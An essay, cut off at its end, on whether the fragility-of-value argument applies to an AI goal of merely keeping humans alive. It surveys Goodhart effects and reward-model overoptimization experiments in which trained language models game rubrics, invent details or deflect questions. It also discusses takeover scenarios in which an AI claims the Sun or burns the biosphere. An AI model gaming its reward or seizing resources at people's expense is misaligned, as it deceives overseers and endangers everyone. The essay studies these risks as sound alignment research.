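# Does the fragility-of-value argument apply to a goal of keeping humans alive?

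## The fragility argument and the survival target

The fragility-of-value argument holds that a very capable AI whose goals nearly matched human values would still steer the future towards something that people, by their own values, would find close to worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set it out in a blog essay, *Value is Fragile* (2009). Many people who expect AI to go badly rely on some version of it when they say that alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, requires extreme precision.

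Leaving humans alive is a much smaller goal for an AI than creating a future that realizes everything people value, and researchers dispute whether the fragility argument also applies to it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, hold that even slight care for humans is a narrow target. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, are among those who doubt this claim.

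### What Yudkowsky concluded in 2009

Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals. He thinks success would look like a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures no human could follow, so the future need not resemble the present. If the inheritance fails, he predicts that the future will be dull.

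Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one part of human value and keeps the rest. In one, a mind has every human value except boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time, as far into space as it can reach. Each replay scores very well on the remaining values, but Yudkowsky considers the total empty. In another, a mind has the right list of enjoyable feelings but does not require them to be about anything real, so it enjoys the thrill of discovery without discovering anything. In a third, a mind makes real discoveries but puts no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He admits he does not know whether this last case is possible.

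Yudkowsky argues that an agent without boredom would not develop it simply because intelligent agents have to try new things. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the action with the highest average score under its goal, weighted by probability. It explores as long as it expects exploring to improve that score, then repeats the best option it has found. He thinks wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of how humans evolved, and that an agent without this desire has no reason to acquire it. More generally, he argues that good things come about because something that values them acts to create them.

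The fragility claim is narrower than its reputation. Yudkowsky wrote that there is more than one human value whose loss alone would empty the future of worth, but that this is not true of every value. His essay leaves open how many of the other losses would be harmless. It is also more a statement of the claim than a proof, and he said that his defence of it was scattered over three quarters of his earlier posts.

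More importantly for a survival goal, he concludes that the future would lose its worth. Nothing in the boredom example kills anyone, and the people in it could be in excellent health while repeating the same perfect afternoon billions of times. His closing image, a universe tiled with paperclips, does leave no room for people. But the deaths there depend on the further premise that the AI has a use for the matter and energy people live on and no reason to leave them any. An argument for extinction has to supply that premise, which the fragility argument does not need.

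### Sensitive to what?

In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarizes the usual lesson as the claim that extreme optimization for a slightly wrong utility function tends to lead to a valueless or horrible outcome. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. Extreme optimization is the pursuit of a goal with enough power and search to reach its highest-scoring outcomes, however unusual. The claim needs a separate argument for why such a search would turn a small error into a large loss, and Carlsmith calls the best one he has seen less than airtight.

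In the same year, he also gave a general definition that mentions neither humans nor AI. Under this definition, if two value systems differ at least slightly, intensely optimizing the future for one will produce a result that is quite low in value by the other.

Under this definition, the claim also applies between people. Carlsmith notes that some of his friends hold values that Yudkowsky's examples treat as ruinous: they would be content with the same bliss on repeat, or with life inside an experience machine. If they would still think so after reflection, then from Yudkowsky's perspective they are in roughly the same position as a paperclip maximizer. But Carlsmith thinks that a great many humans, given control of the universe, would do far better than paperclips. He separates the judgement that they would not kill everyone from the judgement that they would make the future a good place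 to live, and the definition covers only the second.

The argument depends heavily on what "slightly" means. Carlsmith relays Grace's objection that deleting boredom or consciousness is a rather specific way of being slightly different. Yudkowsky has at times claimed more than the 2009 essay does, writing that if one began to mutate an exact thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what the AI created would drop off rapidly.

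Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, suggested a reading that at least clarifies what people disagree about. He treats fragility as sensitivity, meaning how much the desirability of an outcome changes when the starting point of the process that leads to it changes slightly. Whether value is fragile therefore has no answer until someone specifies the change and the process. For example, the same flawed goal might be disastrous in an AI that searches without limit but harmless in one designed to optimize only mildly.

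Turner cites a bound that shows how much depends on the kind of change. Suppose the wrong goal $u'$ differs from the right goal $u$ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every possible outcome. Let $x'$ be the outcome that is best according to $u'$, and $x^*$ the one that is really best. Then

$$u(x') \;\ge\; u'(x') - \varepsilon \;\ge\; u'(x^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; u(x^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

So perfect optimization of the wrong goal loses at most $2\varepsilon$. Turner gives this bound per time step, so losses can still add up over a long future. Errors that are small everywhere cause no sudden collapse, however hard the AI optimizes. The boredom example falls outside the bound because its error is not small everywhere. The goal with boredom and the goal without it nearly agree on ordinary human lives, but on an endless loop of one experience, the goal without boredom gives close to the top score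 and the goal with it gives close to zero. A small change to the text of a goal can therefore greatly change the scores of exactly the outcomes an optimizer would look for.

Yudkowsky judges the outcome by the worth of the whole future. If we judged it by whether people are alive instead, the same AI with the same error might do well.

### Survival as a target

A survival target is the goal of keeping either existing humans or humanity as a whole alive, regardless of how well they live. These goals differ, because an AI that killed a billion people would fail to keep existing humans alive even though humanity survived.

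Yudkowsky has argued about human survival as well as about the value of the future. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says he is not asking for alignment on exact human values. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out some decisive engineering task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He wrote that, with current techniques, even an AI that does not take literally everyone apart is too much to ask for.

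His complaint in that passage is about how badly people aim, while the fragility argument is about the size of the target. The passage therefore does not apply the fragility argument to survival. People can aim badly at a large target or well at a tiny one, so only the target's size bears on whether the 2009 argument carries over.

It helps to separate three grades of outcome:

- Bare survival: people are alive.
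- Acceptable survival: people are alive in conditions they would accept.
- Flourishing: the future is about as good as it could be.

If an AI keeps someone fed and healthy in a locked room for eighty years, that person has bare survival. Most people would accept a free and fairly comfortable life among friends, though nobody would call it the best the universe could offer. The fragility claim is about flourishing. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) likewise describes "eutopia", his name for a future close to the best, as fragile.

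An outcome can get a high grade for keeping humans alive and a very low grade for how much of the future's potential value it achieves. Suppose an AI takes control of everything beyond the solar system and leaves the Earth and the Sun to the people who now live here. It cures their diseases and does not interfere in how they govern themselves. Eight billion people live as long as they like, and mostly they enjoy it. The AI uses everything else to make paperclips. The Milky Way alone has something like a hundred billion stars, so humans have kept at most about one star in a hundred billion. If the value of a future grows in proportion to the resources that go into good things, almost all of the potential value is lost, even though everyone now alive is doing well.

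That "if" is questionable. This future contains "almost nothing of worth" only relative to what it could have contained. Yudkowsky also described a valueless future as one whose loss nobody would mourn, and people would certainly mourn this Earth. Someone who thinks value levels off once there is plenty of it may not consider this future a catastrophe. MacAskill, who asks which moral views are "fussy" about the future, treats bounded and unbounded views separately. A person whose main concern is that their children not die may care very little about the missing galaxies.

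### How a goal can be wrong

An error is a departure from some correct goal, so there has to be a standard of correctness. For a full-values target, the usual candidate is extrapolated volition, or what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* describes Yudkowsky's version, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, as an AI making the decisions that people would agree with if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. A survival target needs a much less demanding standard, since a doctor can tell whether a person is alive, except in some hard cases.

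Errors also differ in kind, and there is no reason to expect a survival target to react to all of them in the same way. (That an AI "cares" about something means here only that its goal gives the thing some weight.)

In a *weight error*, the AI cares about the right thing, but too little or too much. Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, gives an example of people making this error in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022): the people who oversee an AI might overweight the values of a contemporary religion or ideology and underweight other moral concerns. If the target is human survival, an AI with a weight error might want people to live but want paperclips a billion times more. Even that might not be fatal, since Christiano has suggested that a trillionth of an AI's concern might be enough to spare people.

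An AI with a *concept error* cares about something close to the right thing, such as the feeling of discovery instead of discovery itself, or beating hearts instead of living people.

An *omission* leaves something that matters out of the goal altogether. The standard example is a goal that leaves out boredom. Another would be a survival goal that covers everyone alive today but doesn't mention their future children.

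A *sign error* makes an AI work against what its makers meant it to promote. For example, a misplaced minus sign in a survival goal would reward deaths. A sign error is one way to get a near miss, a goal that is close to the intended one but differs in a way that produces a very bad outcome.

The line between a missing value and a wrongly specified one is not sharp. Yudkowsky presents the mind that feels discovery without discovering anything as a case of omission, because it lacks the idea that feelings should refer to something. But it could equally be described as having the wrong concept of discovery. His third example, the mind that puts no value on experience, is also an omission. So the 2009 essay illustrates fragility almost entirely with missing values and includes little about values that are present at the wrong strength.

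A survival target deliberately omits most of what humans value, including novelty, friendship, freedom, discovery and nearly everything else on Yudkowsky's list. It therefore fails as a recipe for flourishing, but someone can accept this and still doubt that survival is a narrow target. The remaining question is whether further errors, in the survival goal itself, lead to people dying or living in conditions they would not accept.

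People who agree about what the errors are can still disagree about how serious they are. One commenter on Dai's post thought most readers there would find it unfortunate but acceptable if the arrival of superintelligence left some ideology with too much weight, because something recognizably human would have survived. The commenter made an exception for defects that become permanent. Dai replied that the risk of defects becoming permanent was still very high, even with an AI that accepts correction.

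### Two meanings of "broad basin"

People who think good outcomes do not require a perfect goal often say there is a "broad basin" of good-enough goals. They can mean either of two things by this.

They may mean the range of acceptable goals, which is the set of AI goals whose pursuit leaves people in acceptable conditions. The range is broad if many different goals would do. In this picture the AI's goal is fixed, and whether people are all right depends on what happens when the AI pursues it.

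Or they may mean a basin of attraction, the set of starting goals that would move towards the intended one through correction or reflection. Christiano uses this meaning in *Corrigibility* (2017). A corrigible AI, in his sense, helps its overseers find and fix its mistakes and stay in control of it. It may know its overseer's preferences only approximately, but it knows that the overseer would want the approximation improved, so it helps improve it. Christiano concluded that alignment is not a narrow target that people must hit exactly and then preserve. Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, expects the process to repair the visible faults and stall before it reaches the ones that matter. One commenter on Dai's post guessed that the basin for human values themselves is very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others.

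An AI's goal can be within the acceptable range without attraction towards better goals, and vice versa. An AI with a crude and permanent goal of leaving the Earth alone might fall within that range, although nothing will ever improve that goal. A corrigible AI might have a goal today that would be disastrous at full power, but still reach a good outcome because its overseers keep correcting it. Evidence about what an AI would do with a given goal helps show whether that goal is in the range, while evidence about how its goals change helps show whether there is attraction. *Corrigibility* combines the two in the phrase "broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes", which makes it easy to treat support for one as support for both.

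The question about survival then has two parts. Does a survival target tolerate errors that a full-values target does not? If so, is the result worth having, given that it may be no more than bare survival?

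## How a small error in a goal becomes a large loss

Turner's bound does not cover errors that are small on ordinary outcomes and large on the highest-scoring ones. Goodhart's law is the usual reason for expecting such errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give its common wording in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The measure is a proxy, which stands in for the real goal and is easier to write down or compute.

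A proxy can fail under pressure in several ways, and they differ a lot in how much damage they do. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy score is the true value $X$ plus some independent noise $Z$, so whoever picks the highest score is partly picking for luck. If $X$ and $Z$ both follow normal distributions, the expected true value of an option with score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + (\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

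If the noise varies as much as the true value does, only half of every gain in the score is real. Pushing for a higher score still improves the outcome on average.

Extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not outside them, can make the loss much larger. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy learned from a set of answers in which the longer ones were always better. An optimizer following this proxy keeps lengthening its answers well after the extra length stops helping. Yudkowsky's example of a single experience repeated endlessly is another case.

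### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that leaving something out of a goal leads to this kind of failure under certain conditions. In their model, a human's utility $U$ rises with each of $L$ numerical attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so once they run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy for $U$ that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

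The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor, even though the proxy doesn't reward lowering it. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

How bad this is depends on the floor. If an omitted attribute can only fall from excellent to good, the human may not mind much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit:

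- Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either physically impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ is compact for every $u$.)
- The floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

For any level of utility, however terrible, there is then a floor low enough that optimizing the proxy ends below that level. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, the guarantee does not hold for some incomplete proxy. The condition tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute matters less to the human or is harder to produce. Trades between attributes that are worthwhile at the start then become bad.

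"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each has a numerical level, and the squares of the four levels can sum to at most 100. The designers can include only two attributes in the proxy goal they give the system. Whichever two they choose, users eventually end up worse off than at the start. But if no attribute can fall below zero, the loss is modest. An even split among all four gives each a level of 5, for a total of 20, while an even split between two, with the others at zero, still gives a total of about 14.

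Losses are far larger when every attribute is essential. Suppose four attributes share a budget of 4, and utility is the sum of their natural logarithms. As any attribute approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. An even split gives each attribute 1, and since $\ln 1 = 0$, total utility is 0, which is the best this budget allows. Now suppose the proxy counts only three of the four. The optimizer drains the fourth until it reaches its floor, say 0.01, and each of the others rises to 1.33. True utility is then

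$$3\ln 1.33 + \ln 0.01 \approx 0.86 - 4.61 = -3.75.$$

| Omitted attribute | Each of the others | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.79 | −1.52 |
| 0.01 | 1.33 | 0.86 | −3.75 |
| 0.0001 | 1.33 | 0.86 | −8.35 |

An optimizer that stopped with the omitted attribute at 0.1 would already have more than nine tenths of the available proxy gain. Lowering the attribute from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds less than 0.01 to the proxy and lowers true utility by another 4.6. Most of the harm therefore comes from pursuing the last small gain in the proxy, which is why the word "extreme" matters so much in the fragility claim.

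By the same arithmetic, an incomplete proxy can look good for a while. Suppose the world starts with 0.5 of each attribute and half the budget unspent, which gives a true utility of −2.77. If the optimizer uses the unspent budget first, it raises the three attributes it counts to 1.17 each, and true utility climbs to −0.23. Someone who checked on it during this stage would see only improvement. The optimizer starts draining the fourth attribute only after the unspent budget is gone.

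Reviewers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) but questioned how well its results apply to current real-world settings, according to the conference's meta-review. The paper's model also assumes that the robot is free to lower any attribute the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot had to keep those attributes at their current levels, a suitably chosen proxy would equal true utility, so every gain on the proxy would be a gain in true utility. They add that nobody knows how to impose this restriction reliably on a large and unknown set of attributes.

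### Listing inputs and naming the outcome

Whether an omission from a goal of keeping humans alive kills people depends on how the goal describes survival. Suppose the designers list what people need as food, air and warmth, but forget water. An AI that optimizes this list has a reason to pipe all the drinking water into greenhouses to grow more food. That single omission would kill people within days, because more food, air and warmth cannot make up for a lack of water.

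The designers could instead specify the outcome itself, that these people are alive. Water then matters to the AI even though nobody mentioned it, because without water the people die and the AI fails. A physician who listed a sailor's needs in 1700 would have left out vitamin C, since nobody had identified it. But if he had asked a capable optimizer to keep the sailors alive, it would have looked for whatever was killing them and found a way to supply fresh fruit. In the model's terms, a goal defined by the outcome depends on every input that survival depends on, so it leaves none of them out.

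Capability therefore has opposite effects in the two cases. As an AI becomes more capable, it drains an unlisted input faster and more completely if its goal is a list, but gets better at working out what people need before they run short if its goal names the outcome. This second effect is a considerable advantage of a survival target. It is harder to get with a full-values target, because nobody can name a flourishing future as briefly as "these people are alive".

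The advantage covers only what survival requires. People can stay alive without privacy, work or the freedom to climb mountains. An AI whose only goal was human survival would give these up wherever doing so slightly lowered the risk of death, just as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot gives up attributes its goal doesn't mention. Naming the outcome also makes the goal depend heavily on the AI's concept of "alive", which could be wrong.

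Designers often reward an AI for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a theorem about how harmful this can be. In its main example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward $M$, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything comparable again. An intermediate state on the way to the goal should earn nothing. If the proxy reward mistakenly gives $M/20$ for each time step spent there, the agent earns the most proxy reward by staying in that state forever.

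As a rough illustration, suppose an AI gets a large reward for each famine it relieves and a small, steady reward for keeping a granary full. Relieving a famine empties the granary, and refilling it takes years. If the steady reward over those years adds up to more than the reward for relieving the famine, the AI keeps the grain and lets people starve.

The stepping-stone example also shows a weakness in Turner's bound. The proxy is never wrong by more than $M/20$ per step, so the bound limits the loss to $M/10$ per step. But the large reward comes so rarely that even the best policy averages less than $M/20$ per step, so the agent can lose everything it could have gained without exceeding the bound. An error that is small compared with the largest possible reward may be large compared with what an agent can achieve.

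### Grace's faces

Katja Grace doubts that the errors in a real AI's goal would be this crude, because nobody has to write human values down as a list. A machine-learning system could learn what human flourishing looks like from many scenarios, much as existing systems learn what faces look like from photographs. A person describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, but the faces that modern systems generate, though imperfect, are usually very face-like and have nostrils. Grace considers forgetting that consciousness is good to be the same kind of mistake as forgetting the nostrils. She also suspects that a written description could come fairly close if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it, instead of one writer spending an hour.

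The best-known reply is that generating a typical face is a different task from finding the most face-like image possible. One commenter on Grace's essay proposed finding the image that a classifier scores as most cat-like and checking whether it looks like a cat to us. The commenter then found a possibly discouraging answer in research on visualizing neural networks. When researchers adjust an image to make a network's neurons respond as strongly as possible, they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns that look nothing like a cat.

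Both results can be true of the same network. A generator produces images similar to the photographs in its training data, and its learned concept of a face is good for images like those. A maximizer searches all possible images, including vast numbers unlike anything in the training data, and picks the one that scores highest. Grace's comparison is therefore reassuring about an AI that mostly does what a decent person would do in its position, but much less so about an AI that treats its learned concept of a good future as a score to maximize.

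Another critic compared rare errors in a face generator with rare errors in an AI that controls the world. Nobody minds if the generator produces one grotesque face in a million images, and its developers can fix it, but if the AI makes one catastrophic choice in a million, there may be nobody left to fix it.

The reply is not conclusive either. The commenter who proposed the cat test also noted that it may take an adversary to find the inputs on which a network goes badly wrong, and an AI pursuing a slightly wrong goal isn't trying to fool itself. An optimizer editing an image can also set every pixel as it likes, while an AI acting in the world is limited to what is physically possible. Another commenter expected that networks trained on richer data, including touch, sound and the results of their own actions, would form concepts much closer to ours.

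A defender of Grace's comparison conceded that faces and human values differ in an important way, since people can tell at a glance whether a picture shows a face but cannot evaluate every action an AI takes in pursuit of human values. Survival is closer to faces in this respect. Developers could collect millions of clear examples of living and dead people, and they would notice if an AI confused the two. This should remove the crude errors Grace has in mind, but it would do less to prevent errors that appear only in situations the examples don't cover.

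### What happens when people optimize a learned proxy

Researchers have measured how learned proxies for the quality of written answers behave when a model is optimized against them, but they have not done this for anything like human survival. The standard setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and a language model is trained to score highly on the reward model.

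Gao and colleagues wanted to know what happens to real quality as the score rises. Because human judgements are expensive, they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) stand in for the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these. They then optimized against the proxies in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimization by how far the resulting distribution of answers had moved from the original one. If $d$ is the square root of that distance (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence), the gold score followed

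$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how well the proxy tracks quality at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the two diverge. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Since regressional Goodhart alone cannot make the gold score fall, Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. They see a resemblance to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because a proxy that ignores relevant features would fail in a similar way.

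Two of their results support Grace's view. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so better learning made the proxy more robust, and it did so smoothly. A 6-billion-parameter language model also exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion, although the researchers had expected the larger one to reach its peak sooner. However, they tested only two sizes and warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same kind of curve to methods that train no separate reward model.

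More recent experiments find the same rise and fall with a newer kind of reward, based on a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. A second language model, the judge, checks which criteria an answer meets. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics. Every 20 training steps, they graded its answers to a separate set of medical questions with both the training judge and a stronger judge. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. A constant bias in either judge could not produce this pattern, because it would change all of that judge's scores by the same amount.

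When Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, the decline on science questions shrank but did not disappear. Their explanation is that a model cannot rely as easily on a shortcut if the criterion it satisfies is often removed.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a rubric score can mislead, which correspond closely to concept errors and omissions. The judge may misread a criterion, for example by accepting a related idea in place of the one the rubric requires, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. The paper measures misreadings by taking the criteria that a model newly satisfied according to its training judge, and calculating the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak training judge, this share rose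 during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions, and did not grow during training.

The strong judge did not fix the rubric's omissions. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less factually correct, relevant and concise. This result is about as close as current experiments come to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. It also limits what Grace's argument can show, since better learning greatly reduced the misreadings but could not supply what the rubric left out.

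*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that were equally accurate overall but had different weaknesses, and neither checked facts. One gave higher scores for confident detail, and in 97% to 100% of tests, models trained on it invented details about things that do not exist. The other rewarded signs of diligence, and models trained on it learned to deflect factual questions. Depending on the setup, 41% to 66% of the gain in reward score did not reflect a real gain in quality. The average accuracy of a learned goal therefore seems to be a poor guide to what an optimizer will do with it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that a reward model's accuracy matters among the highest-quality answers, since those are the ones an optimizer has to choose between.

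More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted distance from the original model. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization brings no more real improvement and risks making things worse. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$. On this formula, a thousand times as much data therefore doubles the amount of useful optimization and raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. If anything similar holds for goals in the world, learning a goal well enough to withstand extreme optimization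 would take an enormous number of examples.

These experiments show that learned proxies diverge from what they stand for under ordinary amounts of training, but not that nearly everything of value is lost. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the weak judge, the model's score on an outside benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, but it was still higher than before training.

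Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy have tried to define formally when a wrong goal leads to catastrophe and when it leads only to a poorer result. Their *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) compares the value an AI produces with the value people would get if nobody deployed it, and with the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The second value is usually far lower than the first because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, and a catastrophic AI undoes that work. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), they give conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed goal about outcomes provably leads to catastrophe. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from competence. They also find that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe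 and produces valuable results.

A survival goal would be a fixed goal about outcomes, so its modesty alone does not exempt it from this argument. But the argument applies only if the error in the goal affects its highest-scoring outcomes. If those outcomes all contain living people, they are still related to human preferences, even if they are bad in other ways.

### How extreme the optimization has to be

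Joe Carlsmith considers it an open question how much optimization it takes before two value systems lead to very different outcomes. For human values and a love of paperclips, it takes very little, because even a half-hearted pursuit of one produces little that matters under the other. But these two value systems are very different to begin with, and Carlsmith worries that using paperclips as the standard example makes value look more fragile than it is. The example also brings in other assumptions, such as that the AI always wants more resources.

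He suggests considering instead an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. In most situations it would behave much like an AI with the right concepts. Similarly, a person who wants to maximize total happiness and one who wants to maximize average happiness would support most of the same hospitals. They would disagree sharply only about unusual options, which they would have to search for. On this view, the fragility argument depends largely on extreme optimization, which breaks correlations that hold in ordinary life. If people could build AIs that optimize less hard, a slightly wrong goal might do little harm.

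*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a toy model small enough to calculate exactly. The results suggest that the loss from an error in a goal depends on where the error lies. A system chooses among a few possible outputs and starts with an average true reward of 0.31. Two proxies for that reward have the same largest error, 0.9. The first overrates bad outputs that the system rarely produces at first. Optimizing it raises the true reward to about 0.67 before the reward falls again, and a method that can't move far from the system's starting behavior ends at 0.60. The second proxy overrates an output that is already common. Optimizing it lowers the true reward from the beginning, and even the limited method can end at 0.04, with a proxy score of 0.87. Limiting how far the system can move therefore protects against errors about outputs that are rare at first, but does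 little about errors about outputs that are already common.

A survival goal could contain either kind of error. If its only errors are to count as living people some arrangements of matter that nobody has ever seen, an AI that sticks to familiar means, such as medicine, food and shelter, might never encounter them. But the goal might instead score highest when people lie sedated in hospital beds, where they cannot fall down the stairs or get into a car. An AI could bring that about by familiar means, since every large hospital already has the beds and the drugs.

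## Caring too little: how small a concern for humans would be enough

An AI might understand exactly what keeping people alive means and still not want it very much. Christiano argues that the AI's concern would have to fall enormously short before anyone died as a result. In a 2023 exchange with Soares, he considered an AI that gives some fraction of its resources to helping existing weaker creatures get what they want. Soares named this trait "pseudokindness", since ordinary kindness suggests much more. Christiano thinks even a trillionth of the AI's resources might be enough for people to live well, because the AI would have so many and people need so few.

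Christiano's evidence is how humans treat other animals. People care a little about what cows want, even though cows have no power over them, and he thinks humanity devotes well over a millionth of its resources to the preferences of weak creatures. A millionth of the world's yearly output is a little over $100 million, and a few large animal charities together spend more than that. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to such preferences. He finds that confidence hard to justify, because humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they devote at least a million times that share.

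Yudkowsky replies, as Christiano summarizes him, that human kindness depended on a series of accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favours, couldn't keep exact accounts of who owed what, lived mostly among allies, and understood other people by empathizing with them. An AI trained by present methods would share almost none of this history. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same list. If ten accidents each made humans a bit kinder, then kindness has many possible causes, and a different kind of mind probably has ten others. Some possible causes are already part of AI training, since developers reward systems for doing what people like and train them to imitate people. And the more an AI's preferences are a jumble of many parts, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind.

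Christiano did find one counter-argument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were still fairly unintelligent, and it might have removed their kindness if it had kept selecting as hard after they became smarter. Developers do keep training AIs as they become smarter. Christiano thinks this matters only if kindness puts the AI at a disadvantage during training, but he agrees that enough training on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

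The comparison with animals is also uncomfortable because, as one commenter pointed out, humans spend far more on eating cows than on protecting them. Christiano claims only that people don't kill cows for arbitrarily small reasons; they do it to get something they want. A tiny concern therefore protects the weak only when the strong give up very little by leaving them alone.

### What a trillionth of the Sun would buy

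The Sun gives off about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts. A trillionth of that is $3.8 \times 10^{14}$ watts, about 19 times the power humanity now uses. Shared among eight billion people, it comes to about 48 kilowatts each. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping everyone's body running would take about two thousandths of that trillionth.

Leaving the Earth as it is would cost more. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the planet depends on the Earth's radius $R$ and its distance $d$ from the Sun:

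$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{(6.4\times 10^{6})^2}{4\,(1.5\times 10^{11})^2} \approx 4.5\times 10^{-10}.$$

The Earth receives about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output. If an AI surrounded the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere) and let only a trillionth of the light through to the Earth, the planet would get less than a four-hundredth of its present sunlight, and its surface would freeze within months. People could perhaps survive in sealed habitats on that trillionth, which comes to about 48 kilowatts per person. If indoor crops turn about 1% of the light they receive into food, feeding one person takes roughly 10 kilowatts of light. But almost everything else alive on Earth would die. With a billionth of the Sun's output, humans could keep all of the Earth's sunlight and have as much again to spare.

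These figures help explain a remark by Christiano. Soares had raised the possibility that an AI would destroy people's bodies but keep records of their brains and run them later as simulations. Christiano said the difference between this and simply dying was important for an AI that gives a trillionth, but that at a billionth he didn't think the humans had to die at all.

Keeping the Earth habitable would also slow the AI's building. One commenter estimated that sparing the planet might delay its expansion into space by a month, which Christiano thought roughly right. How much a month matters depends on how patient the AI is. If it values all times equally and expects to use its resources for ten billion years, a month's delay loses it about 8 trillionths of the total value. If it discounts the future at 10% a year, the same delay loses it about 0.8%, a share about a billion times larger.

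Soares adds that an AI could burn living things for fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimates that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he is quoting the figure from old memory. The extra energy might let the AI's probes reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. An AI with collectors all around the Sun would gather the equivalent of ten days of the Earth's sunlight in less than half a millisecond, but burning the biosphere could put an AI that still has only the Earth up to ten days ahead. The AI therefore has the most reason to use up the Earth early on, when it has little else.

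### Yudkowsky's $77

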